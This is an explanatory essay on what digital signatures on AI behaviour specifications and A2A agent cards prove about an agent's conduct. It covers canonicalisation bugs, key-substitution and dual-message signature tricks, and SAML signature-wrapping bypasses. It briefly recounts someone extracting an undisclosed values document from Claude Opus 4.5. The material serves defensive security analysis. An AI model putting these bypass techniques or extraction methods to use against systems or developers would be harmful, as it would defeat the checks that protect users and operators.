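# Cryptographic signing of AI behaviour specifications: what signatures prove and do not prove about an agent's conduct

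## What is a behaviour specification, and what does it mean to sign one?

A behaviour specification is a document that sets out how an AI model or agent should act. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, spending money, sending messages or calling other agents. Some specifications are long essays, and others are a page of structured data that a program can read. The companies behind the largest models publish theirs. Since 2025, some agent developers have digitally signed the documents that describe their agents.

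A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key signed an exact sequence of bytes. But a customer who deals with an agent mostly cares how the agent will behave, and a signature on a document about the agent doesn't show that by itself.

### Prose specifications

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the company's Model Spec as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model, which OpenAI now calls GPT instead of "the assistant", should work out what people actually want rather than follow their instructions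 word for word. OpenAI also dropped most of the old style rules and added guidance on using past chats and memories, supporting people's own choices and following social norms.

The Spec also contains a chain of command, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. Root-level instructions, which rank highest, still come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override guidelines, which rank lower. However, the principle "Control and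 communicate side effects" moved from root level to user level. The practical effect may be small, but the change shows that a rule can stay in a specification and still lose some of its force between versions.

The Spec combines instructions to the model with commentary and OpenAI's promises about its own conduct. In the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the overview is mainly for human readers, and the rest consists of direct instructions to the model, with commentary set apart in blocks. The overview also contains "red-line principles" that OpenAI commits itself to upholding, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026. As Constantin noted, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so it is not a report of how they behave today.

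Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. The document describes itself as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and credits "several Claude models" among its authors. It reaches the model largely through training, where Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic data and to rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). The public first learned of the text by accident. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in the instructions Anthropic gave it at the start of a chat. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The official release is more than 35,000 tokens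 long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to sign its document. OpenAI gives each version of the Spec a web address that contains its date, and Anthropic hosts the constitution on its own site. Readers therefore rely on the connection to the company's website to know that the text is genuine, and on the company not to alter the page later.

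### System prompts, agent cards and policies

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message. It can be a single line, such as "You are a helpful email assistant", the sample used in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), or it can run to several pages. Anthropic publishes the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, which by Willison's comparison is less than a tenth as long as the constitution. Anthropic seems to publish both texts without signing them.

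In practice, signatures appear on agent cards, which are part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents that Google released in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, describes a card as a manifest that covers the agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. The card is a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. Another agent reads it and decides whether to hand over a task, without human review. A card is a rather limited behaviour specification because it mostly lists skills, and the format has no field for things the agent must never do.

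Signing a card is optional. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists fourteen fields in version 1.0 of the card format, and the signature field is one of the six that are not required. Version 0.3 added that field in July 2025, and version 1.0 set the method for producing and checking a signature (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The server for Bernstein, software that coordinates other agents, publishes a signed card together with the public keys for checking it, and each installation has its own key (Bernstein, *A2A v1.0*).

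It is hard to say how many agents have signed cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid agent cards, but did not report how many were signed. Their probe could reach only public cards, so it leaves out agents inside company networks. Those agents may matter more, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found six that support A2A, all of them enterprise platforms. Support for signatures varies even within a single vendor. One card format in Google Cloud's documentation has a signatures field, while the trimmed format in its *AgentCard* lists none.

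Some agents' signatures cover things other than a specification. The same *2025 AI Agent Index* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as the only one of its 30 agents that signs the requests it sends to websites. A website can use that signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't cover any document about how ChatGPT Agent should act.

Machine-readable policies are the most rule-like kind of specification. Neelou and colleagues, who include contributors from Amazon Web Services, Google and Cisco, propose "behaviour certificates" that list an agent's permissions, such as read-only access to certain files. The agent's developer can issue the certificate, or an organisation can inspect the agent and sign its own. The proposal also includes written policies for each application, and a sample policy forbids an email assistant from modifying or sending emails. The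 September 2025 paper presents a design and leaves the certificate format for further research.

### A travel-booking agent

A made-up case will serve from here on. A company offers an agent that books travel, and it publishes and signs a behaviour specification with three rules:

1. Never pay more than $500 for a trip without asking the customer.
2. Never give the customer's passport number to anyone but the carrier.
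3. Always give honest advice.

A customer is about to give this agent her credit card and passport numbers. Her software downloads the specification, checks the signature and reports that the signature is valid.

The rules are deliberately different from one another. A program can compare a price with $500, and it can track where a passport number is sent if it has a list of the companies that count as carriers. Recognising honest advice takes judgement, and in that respect the last rule is closer to the passages on character in Anthropic's constitution.

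### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from some bytes. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one word or the whole of Anthropic's constitution. Even a small edit changes the hash: for "hello" it begins with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different documents with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the document. A developer can also publish the hash now and the document later. This is called a hash commitment, and it lets readers check that the developer did not change the text in the meantime.

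A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The owner computes a signature from a document and the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the document.

*Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools that AI agents can use, has a compact notation for the two operations. Let $C$ be the content of a card, without its signature. The publisher computes the signature $\sigma$ with the private key $sk$:

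$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{canon}(C))$$

A reader with the public key $vk$ then checks whether

$$\mathrm{Verify}_{vk}(\mathrm{canon}(C), \sigma) = \mathrm{true}$$

The function $\mathrm{canon}$ (canonicalisation) puts the fields in a fixed order and removes optional spacing, so that two copies with the same content yield the same bytes. Signing and checking take negligible time. In *Cartograph*, signing 22 cards took under 50 milliseconds, and checking took under one millisecond per card. The same operations work on any file, including those that hold a model's weights.

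For the travel agent, the whole procedure could follow AG2's *Card Signing*, a manual page from a software framework for building agents:

1. The company generates a key pair and keeps the private key, where possible, away from the server that runs the agent.
2. It puts the specification into canonical form, signs it with the private key, and attaches the signature along with a label that identifies the key.
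3. The customer's software uses the label to look up the public key in a source that it already trusts.
4. It puts the downloaded specification into canonical form again and runs the check, accepting only the signing methods on its own short list.

If someone changes $500 to $5,000 while the document is on its way to the customer, the check fails because the bytes have changed. It also fails if the signer used a different key or a signing method that is not on the list. AG2 gives the same message, "No valid signature found", in all three cases, so the customer can't tell from a failed check what went wrong. Her software should also reject a document with no signature, because otherwise an attacker could just remove it. In AG2, the publisher has to turn on signing and the reader has to turn on checking. If the customer's software never runs the check, the company's signature doesn't protect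 her.

All of this assumes that the customer's software has a reason to connect the public key with the travel company. A certificate, which is a statement signed by a third party that a given public key belongs to a given name, can provide that reason. Web browsers use certificates to recognise websites, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that agents check one another's servers in the same way. (The "behaviour certificates" of Neelou and colleagues list permissions and do not tie a key to a name.) Anyone can still copy a signed card and present it as their own. A draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, would have whoever presents a card prove that they hold the matching private key.

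An attestation is a signed statement about something, made by a named party or device. An auditor might attest that it tested the travel agent on a certain date. A processor with suitable hardware can attest to which software it loaded, which engineers call remote attestation. An attestation's value depends on who signed it and exactly what they stated. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a shared registry of agents, therefore keeps several such statements separate. The signature on an agent card covers the card's content and its publisher's statement. A separate credential records what the registrar declared at registration, and a further proof records what the registry's central platform verified and published. The design forbids using any of these in place of another.

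### The steps from a valid signature to the agent's conduct

Suppose the signature on the travel agent's specification is valid. Five more things have to be true before the customer can conclude that the agent will ask her before it books a $600 trip:

1. The right key: the public key belongs to the travel company, and nobody has used the private key without the company's permission.
2. The right text: the agent receives the same rules that the company signed and the customer read.
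3. The current version: the company has not replaced the signed document with a newer one.
4. The right running system: the model and software that deal with the customer are the ones that the specification describes.
5. Obedience: the agent, once it has the rules, keeps to them.

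## What does a valid signature establish?

The customer cannot infer anything about the travel agent's conduct from a valid signature without adding assumptions of her own. The last assumption she needs is equivalent to the claim she is trying to establish.

### The unforgeability game

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme as a game between an attacker and an honest signer. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, write the game out roughly as follows:

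1. The signer generates a private key $sk$ and a public key $vk$, and gives $vk$ to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends the signer any messages he likes and gets a valid signature on each. He may choose each message after studying the earlier signatures. The signer keeps a list $Q$ of these messages.
3. The attacker outputs a message $m'$ and a signature $\sigma'$.
4. The attacker wins if $\mathrm{Verify}_{vk}(m', \sigma') = \mathrm{true}$ and $m'$ is not in $Q$.

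A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible chance of winning. Formally, the attacker's running time may grow only polynomially with a security parameter $\lambda$, which sets the key length. The attacker's chance of winning must eventually fall below $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$ as $\lambda$ grows.

The rules deliberately favour the attacker, who wins even if $m'$ is gibberish and can have almost anything signed first. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, justified letting the attacker request signatures with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less any document on demand. Such requests matter in the original RSA scheme, where the signature on a product of two numbers is the product of their signatures.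 An attacker who wants a signature on 15 can ask for signatures on 3 and 5 and multiply them. Current RSA standards hash and pad the message before signing, which removes this relationship.

Unforgeability means that an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature on a version of the travel agent's specification that says $5,000 instead of $500, even if he has collected every specification the company ever signed. If the customer's check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly the text she downloaded.

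The guarantee has limits even when the mathematics holds. An attacker who gets the real signer to sign a message has not forged anything, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, because the message is then in $Q$. If a dishonest employee slips the $5,000 version into a folder of files that the company signs automatically every night, the signature on it is genuine. The game also does not model time, so a signature from three years ago verifies as well as one from this morning.

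### When the attacker chooses the key

The standard security definition for signatures assumes that an honest signer generates the keys, but in practice attackers and dishonest signers can generate their own. Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019) warned in *Seems Legit* that the definition therefore omits properties that designers of security protocols might expect. For example, in many modern schemes one signature can verify under several different public keys.

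To check an RSA signature, the verifier raises it to a power $e$ modulo a large number $N$ and compares the result with the padded hash of the message. Both $e$ and $N$ belong to the public key, so an attacker who is free to pick them can choose values that make somebody else's signature pass. This attack is called key substitution.

Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues website certificates automatically, had this problem in an early version of its protocol. A website's owner proved control of the site by posting a signed challenge on it. As Cremers and colleagues recount, an attacker could exploit this even though RSA was unforgeable, by taking a signature that was still on the site, constructing a new key pair under which it verified, and claiming to be the owner. The authority would then issue a certificate that tied the victim's website to the attacker's key.

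Our customer is safe from this attack as long as her software checks the signature only against a key it already trusts. The danger arises when software tries to identify the signer from the signature. If a public record holds the travel company's signature from 2025, a rival could build a key in 2026 that fits it, then claim to have signed the rules first. The company can make such a claim implausible by including its own name and public key in the text it signs.

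A different trick produces one signature that is valid for two texts, and here the suspect is the signer. It works in ECDSA, one of the most widely used schemes. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers $(r, t)$. The signer picks a secret number $k$, derives $r$ from it, and uses the private key $x$ and the hash $h$ of the text to compute

$$t = k^{-1}(h + rx)$$

where all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. The numbers $k$ and $-k$ happen to give the same $r$. A dishonest company can therefore write two specifications with hashes $h_1$ and $h_2$, pick $k$, and only then set its private key to

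$$x = -\frac{h_1 + h_2}{2r}$$

With this key, $k$ and $h_1$ give the same $t$ as $-k$ and $h_2$, so a single signature verifies for both specifications. The customer might save a signed copy with the $500 rule, and the company could then produce a $5,000 version with the same signature during a dispute. Anyone who has both texts can also compute $x$ from the formula, so the company could claim that a stranger signed either version. Unforgeability only protects the company against outsiders, so it doesn't prevent the company from deceiving the customer in this way.

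In some schemes, a person can also sign a message without knowing what it says. With RSA, anyone can recover the message's hash from a signature and the public key, then sign that hash with their own key. This hardly matters for a published specification, which everyone can read, but it could matter for a hash commitment. If a developer publishes a signed hash today and the text next year, a rival can sign the same hash now and later appear to have had the text when it signed.

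Cremers and colleagues studied three properties that rule out these attacks. *Exclusive ownership* means a signature verifies under only one public key. *Message-bound signatures* are valid for only one message, even if the signer chose the key dishonestly. *Non re-signability* means nobody can turn a signature on an unknown message into a signature under another key. The table shows which schemes have each property, including some designed to resist quantum computers.

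| Property | Schemes that have it | Schemes that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive ownership | Ed25519 (LibSodium version), Dilithium | RSA, FALCON |
| Message-bound signatures | Ed25519 (LibSodium version), Dilithium, FALCON, SPHINCS+ | DSA, ECDSA |
| Non re-signability | Ed25519 (LibSodium version), Dilithium | RSA, FALCON |

The results for Dilithium, FALCON and SPHINCS+ apply to the versions their designers had submitted to a US government competition by 2021. Cremers and colleagues expected SPHINCS+ to have the other two properties, but couldn't prove it from standard assumptions.

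They also found a cheap way to add all three properties to any unforgeable scheme, which they call the BUFF transformation (for "Beyond UnForgeability Features"). The signer hashes the message together with the public key, signs the hash, and attaches the hash to the signature:

$$h = H(m, vk), \qquad \sigma^* = (\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(h),\; h)$$

The verifier recomputes $h$ from the text and the key, compares it with the attached copy, and then checks the signature on $h$. A signature could fit two keys or two texts only if two different inputs had the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find such inputs. The scheme adds one hash to each signature, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256.

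The protection against re-signing is weaker than it first appeared. Jelle Don, Serge Fehr and two other researchers found a flaw in it, and in October 2023 Cremers and colleagues repaired the definition by requiring the attacker's side information to be computationally independent of the message. A published hash depends on the message, so the repaired guarantee doesn't seem to cover hash commitments. Developers who commit to a hidden specification would do better to put their own names in the text before hashing it.

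I would not expect most readers of specifications to need any of this.

The attacks matter mainly in disputes over who signed first or which text applied, and a customer who is only checking a current document against a known key can ignore them.

### From a key to a claim about the agent

Suppose, then, that the signature really does tie the text to the key. In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, published a logic that makes the remaining steps explicit. They designed it for computers that have to decide whether to grant a request, such as a request to delete a file. It has three main expressions:

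- **$K$ says $s$.** A message signed with the private key for $K$ contains the statement $s$. "Says" is a technical term here, and it applies to people, companies and keys alike.
- **$K$ speaks for $A$.** Whenever $K$ says something, $A$ says it too.
- **$A$ controls $s$.** If $A$ says $s$, then $s$ is true. Abadi and colleagues describe this as trust in $A$ on the truth of $s$.

Let $T$ be the travel company, $K$ its public key, and $C$ an authority that issues certificates with the key $K_C$. Let $s$ be the statement "the travel agent obeys its specification", and suppose for the moment that the signed file contains it. The customer's software can then reason like this:

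1. $K_C$ speaks for $C$. (assumption: the software came with the authority's key)
2. $K_C$ says that $K$ speaks for $T$. (the certificate is valid)
3. $C$ says that $K$ speaks for $T$. (from 1 and 2)
4. $C$ controls whether $K$ speaks for $T$. (assumption: the authority is right about keys)
5. $K$ speaks for $T$. (from 3 and 4)
6. $K$ says $s$. (the signature on the file is valid)
7. $T$ says $s$. (from 5 and 6)
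8. $T$ controls $s$. (assumption)
9. $s$. (from 7 and 8)

Cryptography supplies lines 2 and 6. The customer can perhaps accept lines 1 and 4, since web browsers routinely rely on similar assumptions. Without line 8, though, the customer can get no further than line 7, which is that the company says its agent obeys.

By definition, line 8 means "if $T$ says $s$, then $s$". Line 7 has already established that $T$ says $s$, so assuming line 8 is logically equivalent to assuming $s$. The customer wanted to know whether the agent obeys, but she can conclude that it does only if she already trusts the company's statement that it does.

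The logic's formal semantics shows how line 7 can be true and line 9 false. It assigns each party a set of possible worlds that fit the party's statements. "$T$ says $s$" is true if $s$ holds in all of those worlds, but the real world doesn't have to be among them. For example, the agent might book a $600 trip without asking in the real world but ask first in another world. If only the other world fits the company's statements, then it is true that the company says the agent asks, even though the agent doesn't ask.

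A valid signature may not establish even line 7. The travel company's file contains three rules but does not state that the company's agent follows them. A developer might publish rules and deny that its models fully follow them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Signing the Model Spec would not make it a claim that the models obey it.

A company's key can also sign a statement that no one at the company meant to make. Schneier (2000) wrote of digital signatures in *CRYPTO-GRAM, November 15, 2000*, "Mathematically, it works beautifully. Semantically, it fails miserably." A handwritten signature is evidence that someone held a document and agreed to it, whereas a digital signature shows that the private key was present in a computer when the computer calculated the signature. The key's owner may never have seen the document, because a malicious program can display one text and sign another.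 Schneier's remedy was a trusted device with its own screen and keyboard, but the signature is then only as trustworthy as the device. The gap between signature and intent is probably wider for agents, since a server can generate and sign an agent card without anyone reading it.

The logic can also handle commands, so it still applies if we read a specification as a set of commands rather than as something true or false. If $s$ is "delete this file", then "$A$ controls $s$" means that the server will obey $A$ when $A$ says $s$. Programmers can ensure this by writing code that checks whether $A$ is on a list of permitted users and, if so, deletes the file. If $s$ is instead "ask before paying more than $500", then "the company controls $s$" means that the travel agent will do as the company says. But if the agent is a language model that merely has the rule in its instructions, no comparable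 code guarantees that it will obey, and the customer's original question remains unanswered.

### Statements that signing makes true

Line 8 is easy to accept for some statements. If the travel company signs "this is the specification of our travel agent", the company's declaration makes the statement true, provided the signer had the authority to make it. If the customer signs "I authorise this $600 payment", she authorises it by signing. Philosophers call such statements performative. Signatures suit them well because the main question is whether the right party made the statement.

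"This new key may sign for us" looks like another example. Abadi and colleagues agreed that it is often reasonable to let a party appoint its own representatives, but they declined to make this a general rule. If the party is a group, any member could use the rule to add new members. *Calculi for Access Control*, a later set of slides by Abadi, derives the same rule as a theorem of a different logic. So even for performative statements, someone has to decide who can make them true, and a junior employee with access to the signing key can't necessarily change company policy.

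The company makes a promise, and perhaps a legally binding one, by signing "we will refund any booking over $500 that the customer did not approve". The signature does not establish that the company will pay the refund.

"The agent asks before it pays more than $500", by contrast, is an empirical statement about how a trained model and the software around it behave in a range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. The company can make it true by training the model well or by adding a program that blocks large payments, but not by signing it. Likewise, "we tested the agent on 200 bookings, and it asked every time" is true only if the company ran those tests and got that result, whether or not it signs the statement.

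The *Threat Model* for Sigstore, a software-signing service, states that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the software is "good". *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) argues that signatures authenticate where a message came from but can't prove in advance that an agent's action complies with a policy. It proposes attaching a mathematical proof to the action itself. For the $500 rule, a payment service could check a proof that the price is below the limit or that the customer has approved the payment. It would not need line 8, because it would no longer be taking the company's word for $s$. The proof would cover only the condition that someone had written in formal terms, and it is hard to imagine a formal version of "always give honest advice".

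### A signer with a good record

People often rely on other people's word. If the travel company has signed many statements about its agents and nearly all have turned out to be true, its signature on a new statement is arguably some evidence that the new statement is true.

It does, but as testimony, which comes in degrees. Line 8 is all or nothing: either the company's word settles the matter or it doesn't. Bayes' rule describes the weaker kind of support:

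$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{signed})}{P(\text{not } s \mid \text{signed})} = \frac{P(s)}{P(\text{not } s)} \times \frac{P(\text{signed} \mid s)}{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{not } s)}$$

The last fraction is the probability that the company signs the statement when it is true, divided by the probability that the company signs when the statement is false. Signing takes almost no effort, so a careless company may sign either way. The fraction is then 1, and the customer learns nothing from the signature about whether the agent obeys.

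As an invented example, suppose the customer thinks that 70% of agents like this one keep to their spending limits. A more careful company signs only if its agent passes a test. Of the agents that keep to their limits, 95% pass, and 20% of the others do too. The fraction is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Multiplying the customer's initial odds of 7 to 3 by 4.75 gives about 11 to 1, so she can now be about 92% confident. The increase comes entirely from the test and the company's policy of signing only after a pass. If she doesn't know the policy, she has to estimate it from the company's record.

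An impostor can't add signed statements to a company's record without its private key, and the company will find it harder to disown signed statements that turn out to be false. A customer who knows which key signed each statement can count how many were true and how many were false.

However, the record has to be about the right kind of statement. A company may have an excellent record of delivering untampered software but none of predicting what its models will do. Past success with one model is also weaker evidence about its successor, since retraining can change behaviour in unintended ways. Even an honest company may be wrong, because its knowledge of the agent comes from a limited number of tests.

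## Is the signed text the text that the agent reads?

Even if the public key belongs to the travel company, the customer still needs the agent to receive the same rules that she read. She reads words on a screen, while the agent's model receives a list of numbers that other software has assembled from the specification and other inputs. Programs convert the text several times along the way. A conversion can invalidate the signature even when the rules stay the same, and it can also alter what the model receives while the signature remains valid.

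### Equal documents with different bytes

Agent cards are written in JSON, which allows the same data to be written in many ways. A program treats `4.50` and `4.5` as the same number and ignores the order of the fields and any line breaks between them, but any of these differences changes the hash.

A signature check can fail on a card that nobody has tampered with, because software often doesn't keep the original bytes. The customer's software may well turn the downloaded card into an internal data structure and discard the text. To check the signature, it then has to write the card out again, and its JSON library may order the fields differently from the company's.

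Canonicalisation avoids this by giving everyone a single way to write the card. A2A uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, built on JavaScript's existing rules for writing JSON. A program that follows it takes these steps:

1. Check the input. No object may contain the same field name twice, all text must be valid Unicode, and every number must fit the 64-bit format that JavaScript uses.
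2. Remove spaces and line breaks between elements. Spaces inside a piece of text stay.
3. Write each piece of text in one way. The code `\u20ac` becomes the character it stands for, €. Only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks keep their codes.
4. Write each number in one way, so that `4.50` becomes `4.5`, `2e-3` becomes `0.002` and `1E30` becomes `1e+30`.
5. Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects. Lists keep their order, because the order of a list may mean something.
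6. Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

The number format can't represent some very long whole numbers exactly, so 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become the same value. If a developer writes a long account number into a card as a number, the signature may also be valid for a neighbouring account number. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

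JCS also does not convert between different ways of storing the same accented letter. An "é" can be one character or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, and CBOR Book's *Determinism* notes that the two look the same but have different bytes. Every program that handles the card therefore has to pass the text on unchanged. If a website's editing tool changes one form to the other after signing, the signature will no longer verify.

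### The empty field

JCS settles how a program writes each value, but not which fields it writes. Here is a cut-down card for the travel agent, in which `\u0024` is the code for a dollar sign:

```json
{
  "name": "Travel Agent",
  "description": "Asks before paying over \u0024500",
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []}
}
```

One program leaves out the empty `extensions` list, which seems to carry no information, and then applies JCS:

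```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Asks before paying over $500","name":"Travel Agent"}
```

Another program writes the list out:

```json
{"capabilities":{"extensions":[],"streaming":false},"description":"Asks before paying over $500","name":"Travel Agent"}
```

Both programs follow RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), but one text has 103 bytes and the other has 119. The hashes therefore differ, and a signature on one text does not verify on the other. JCS itself never removes a field. Trusted Shops' *Test Vectors* provides sample inputs with the correct output and hash for checking a program, and its outputs keep empty lists, empty objects and null values.

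Section 8.4.1 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore adds its own rule. Before applying JCS, a program must keep every required field, even an empty one, and any field marked optional that the publisher explicitly set. It drops all other fields that hold their default value, such as an empty list. In the example, the correct text is the 103-byte one, which omits `extensions` because it is neither required nor marked optional, and keeps `streaming` because the company set it to false.

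To apply this rule, a program needs information about how the A2A format classifies each field and whether the publisher chose the value or software filled it in. The specification's numbered steps for signing and checking, in sections 8.4.2 and 8.4.3, include removing properties with default values and mention no exceptions. A programmer who worked only from those steps would delete `"streaming": false` too.

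The official Python library for A2A made this mistake until February 2026. cchinchilla-dev (2026), in *fix(core): preserve legitimate falsy values in _clean_empty*, reported that its clean-up function removed every `false` and every zero along with the empty values. Programs could thus produce at least four versions of the same small card:

| How the program treats default values | Length of the canonical text |
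|---|---|
| Writes everything out | 119 bytes |
| Follows section 8.4.1 | 103 bytes |
| Removes `false` and empty lists, keeps `capabilities` as an empty object | 86 bytes |
| Removes everything empty or false, like the old Python library | 68 bytes |

The repaired library gives the right answer for this card, but it still removes every empty string and list, including required ones that would be kept under section 8.4.1.

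capiscio-core, a library written in Go that checks agent cards, had the opposite bug. It always wrote out a protocol version and a capabilities object, even when they were empty and the signer had left them out. Cards that the official Python library had signed therefore failed the check, although nobody had altered them. The proposed repair was to omit both fields when they are empty. For `capabilities` that is doubtful, because the A2A specification's own example treats it as a required field. The two libraries could end up agreeing with each other and both departing from the specification.

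Testing a library against itself won't reveal such problems. The Rust library *car-a2a 0.6.0* has no separate step for default values and applies JCS to whatever its own card format produces. Its tests sign and check cards with the same code, so they would pass even if every other library rejected the signed cards. A shared set of test cards covering the A2A rule, with the expected hashes, would catch more problems.

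A2A programs should ignore fields they don't recognise, so that old software can read new cards when the format changes. But if the customer's software is a version behind and discards an unknown field before it canonicalises the card, it will compute the wrong hash.

In all these cases the customer rejects a good card, which is safer than accepting a bad one. But an operator who sees enough false alarms may turn off the check. With payments, the damage can show up years later. Hopley (2026), in *x402-canonicalisation-jcs*, warns that if two programs canonicalise a payment receipt differently, verifiers will reject the receipt and later audits of stored records will fail.

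Exact agreement may be hard for agent developers to achieve at the moment. According to API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), 65 organisations publish an agent card, but only ten publish one that a client following the standard can read.

### One signature, two readings

More worryingly, the old Python library's bug could make one signature valid for two different cards. The library removed fields set to `false` before hashing, so a card with `"streaming": false` had the same canonical bytes as a card with no `streaming` field. The difference matters little for streaming, but if a card had a field that set data sharing to false, an attacker could delete it and software that used the old library would still accept the signature. If that software treated a missing field as permission, it would then share the data.

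Duplicate field names are more dangerous. Suppose the travel company signs a machine-readable policy with a price limit of 500, and an attacker adds a second price limit of 5000 to the file on its way to the payment service. JSON parsers, the programs that turn JSON text into data, handle duplicates differently. Many keep the last value, some keep the first, and others report an error. If the signature checker keeps 500, it will reconstruct the company's original text and accept the signature, but if the program that enforces the limit keeps 5000, it will allow a $5,000 booking.

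Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate names and require software to check for them before it verifies the signature, but the canonicalisation code often can't do this. The sample code in RFC 8785 starts from parsed data, and the parser has usually dropped one of the values by then, so the parser itself has to reject any file with duplicate names.

XML, an older data format, has a long history of such failures. The best-known involve SAML, a standard that lets employees log in to many websites with one company account. The company's login server signs a short XML statement naming the user, and the website checks the signature. In a signature wrapping attack, the attacker rearranges the document so that the website checks the signature on a genuine signed part but takes the username from a part the attacker wrote.

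Canonicalisation can itself let an attacker change what software reads from a signed text. Most XML canonicalisation methods drop comments. Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2018) describes how an attacker could therefore insert a comment into a username and the signature would still be valid. Some software then read only the part of the name before the comment.

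A more recent case involved ruby-saml, a SAML library for Ruby, which used two different XML parsers within one signature check. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how an attacker could write a document in which each parser found a different signature. The library compared the attacker's statement with a hash that the attacker had also supplied, and they matched. It then checked a genuine signature on an unrelated hash, and that was valid too. Both checks passed, but neither showed that the genuine signature covered the statement. As a result, anyone who had a single valid signature from an organisation's login server could log in as any of its users.

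GitHub found that attackers could exploit the flaw in GitLab, a popular code-hosting platform. The fix came out in March 2025, in ruby-saml versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 (The Hacker News, *ruby-saml Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

Vulners' *Authentication Bypass* describes a later flaw of the same kind in ruby-saml. When the canonicalisation step received invalid XML, it returned an empty string, and the library hashed that string instead of stopping. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock*, from December 2025, presents a class of attacks on canonicalisation and uses them to bypass signature checks in Ruby and PHP software. In Node-SAML, a JavaScript library, a logged-in user could delete characters from their own username in a validly signed statement. Securing's *CVE-2025-54419* points out that this is enough to take over someone else's account where anyone can register.

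These attacks target logins rather than agents, and JSON has fewer features for attackers to exploit than XML does. Rundgren and colleagues expected JCS to avoid XML's problems partly because JSON has no default values. But A2A defines its cards in Protocol Buffers, a Google data format that does have default values, which brought back one of those problems.

### Signing the exact bytes

GitHub's advice after the ruby-saml case was to take information only from the exact part of a document that passed the check. The simplest way to do this is to skip canonicalisation and sign the file as it is. DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), a format that developers use mostly for signed records about software, works this way:

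$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{PAE}(\mathit{type}, \mathit{body}))$$

Here $\mathit{body}$ is the exact bytes of the document, and $\mathit{type}$ is a label for the kind of document. The function $\mathrm{PAE}$ joins the two and includes the length of each, so that nobody can pass off part of the label as part of the body. The signer puts the body, the label and the signature in an envelope. The customer's software takes the body out, checks the signature on those bytes, and only then parses them.

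An attacker who adds a second price limit now changes the signed bytes, and the check fails whichever value the parser would have kept. The label also prevents anyone from presenting a signed test report as a specification, even if the travel company signs both with the same key.

The method has drawbacks. The envelope stores the body in base64, an encoding that turns any bytes into plain letters, digits and a few symbols. This makes the body a third longer, and people can't read it until they decode it. Software that expects an ordinary agent card can't read the envelope. Anyone who may need to check the signature later must keep the original bytes, since a database that stores only the values can't recreate them. Rundgren and colleagues preferred canonicalisation because a JSON document remains JSON after signing, which simplifies system design, documentation and logs.

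A company could still sign a file that contains two price limits, and different parsers would read different limits from it. Signing exact bytes stops only outsiders from creating this ambiguity.

The developer should probably sign the bytes of a prose specification, because it is a text file that no program needs to rearrange. Canonicalisation makes more sense for agent cards, which pass through many programs that rewrite them.

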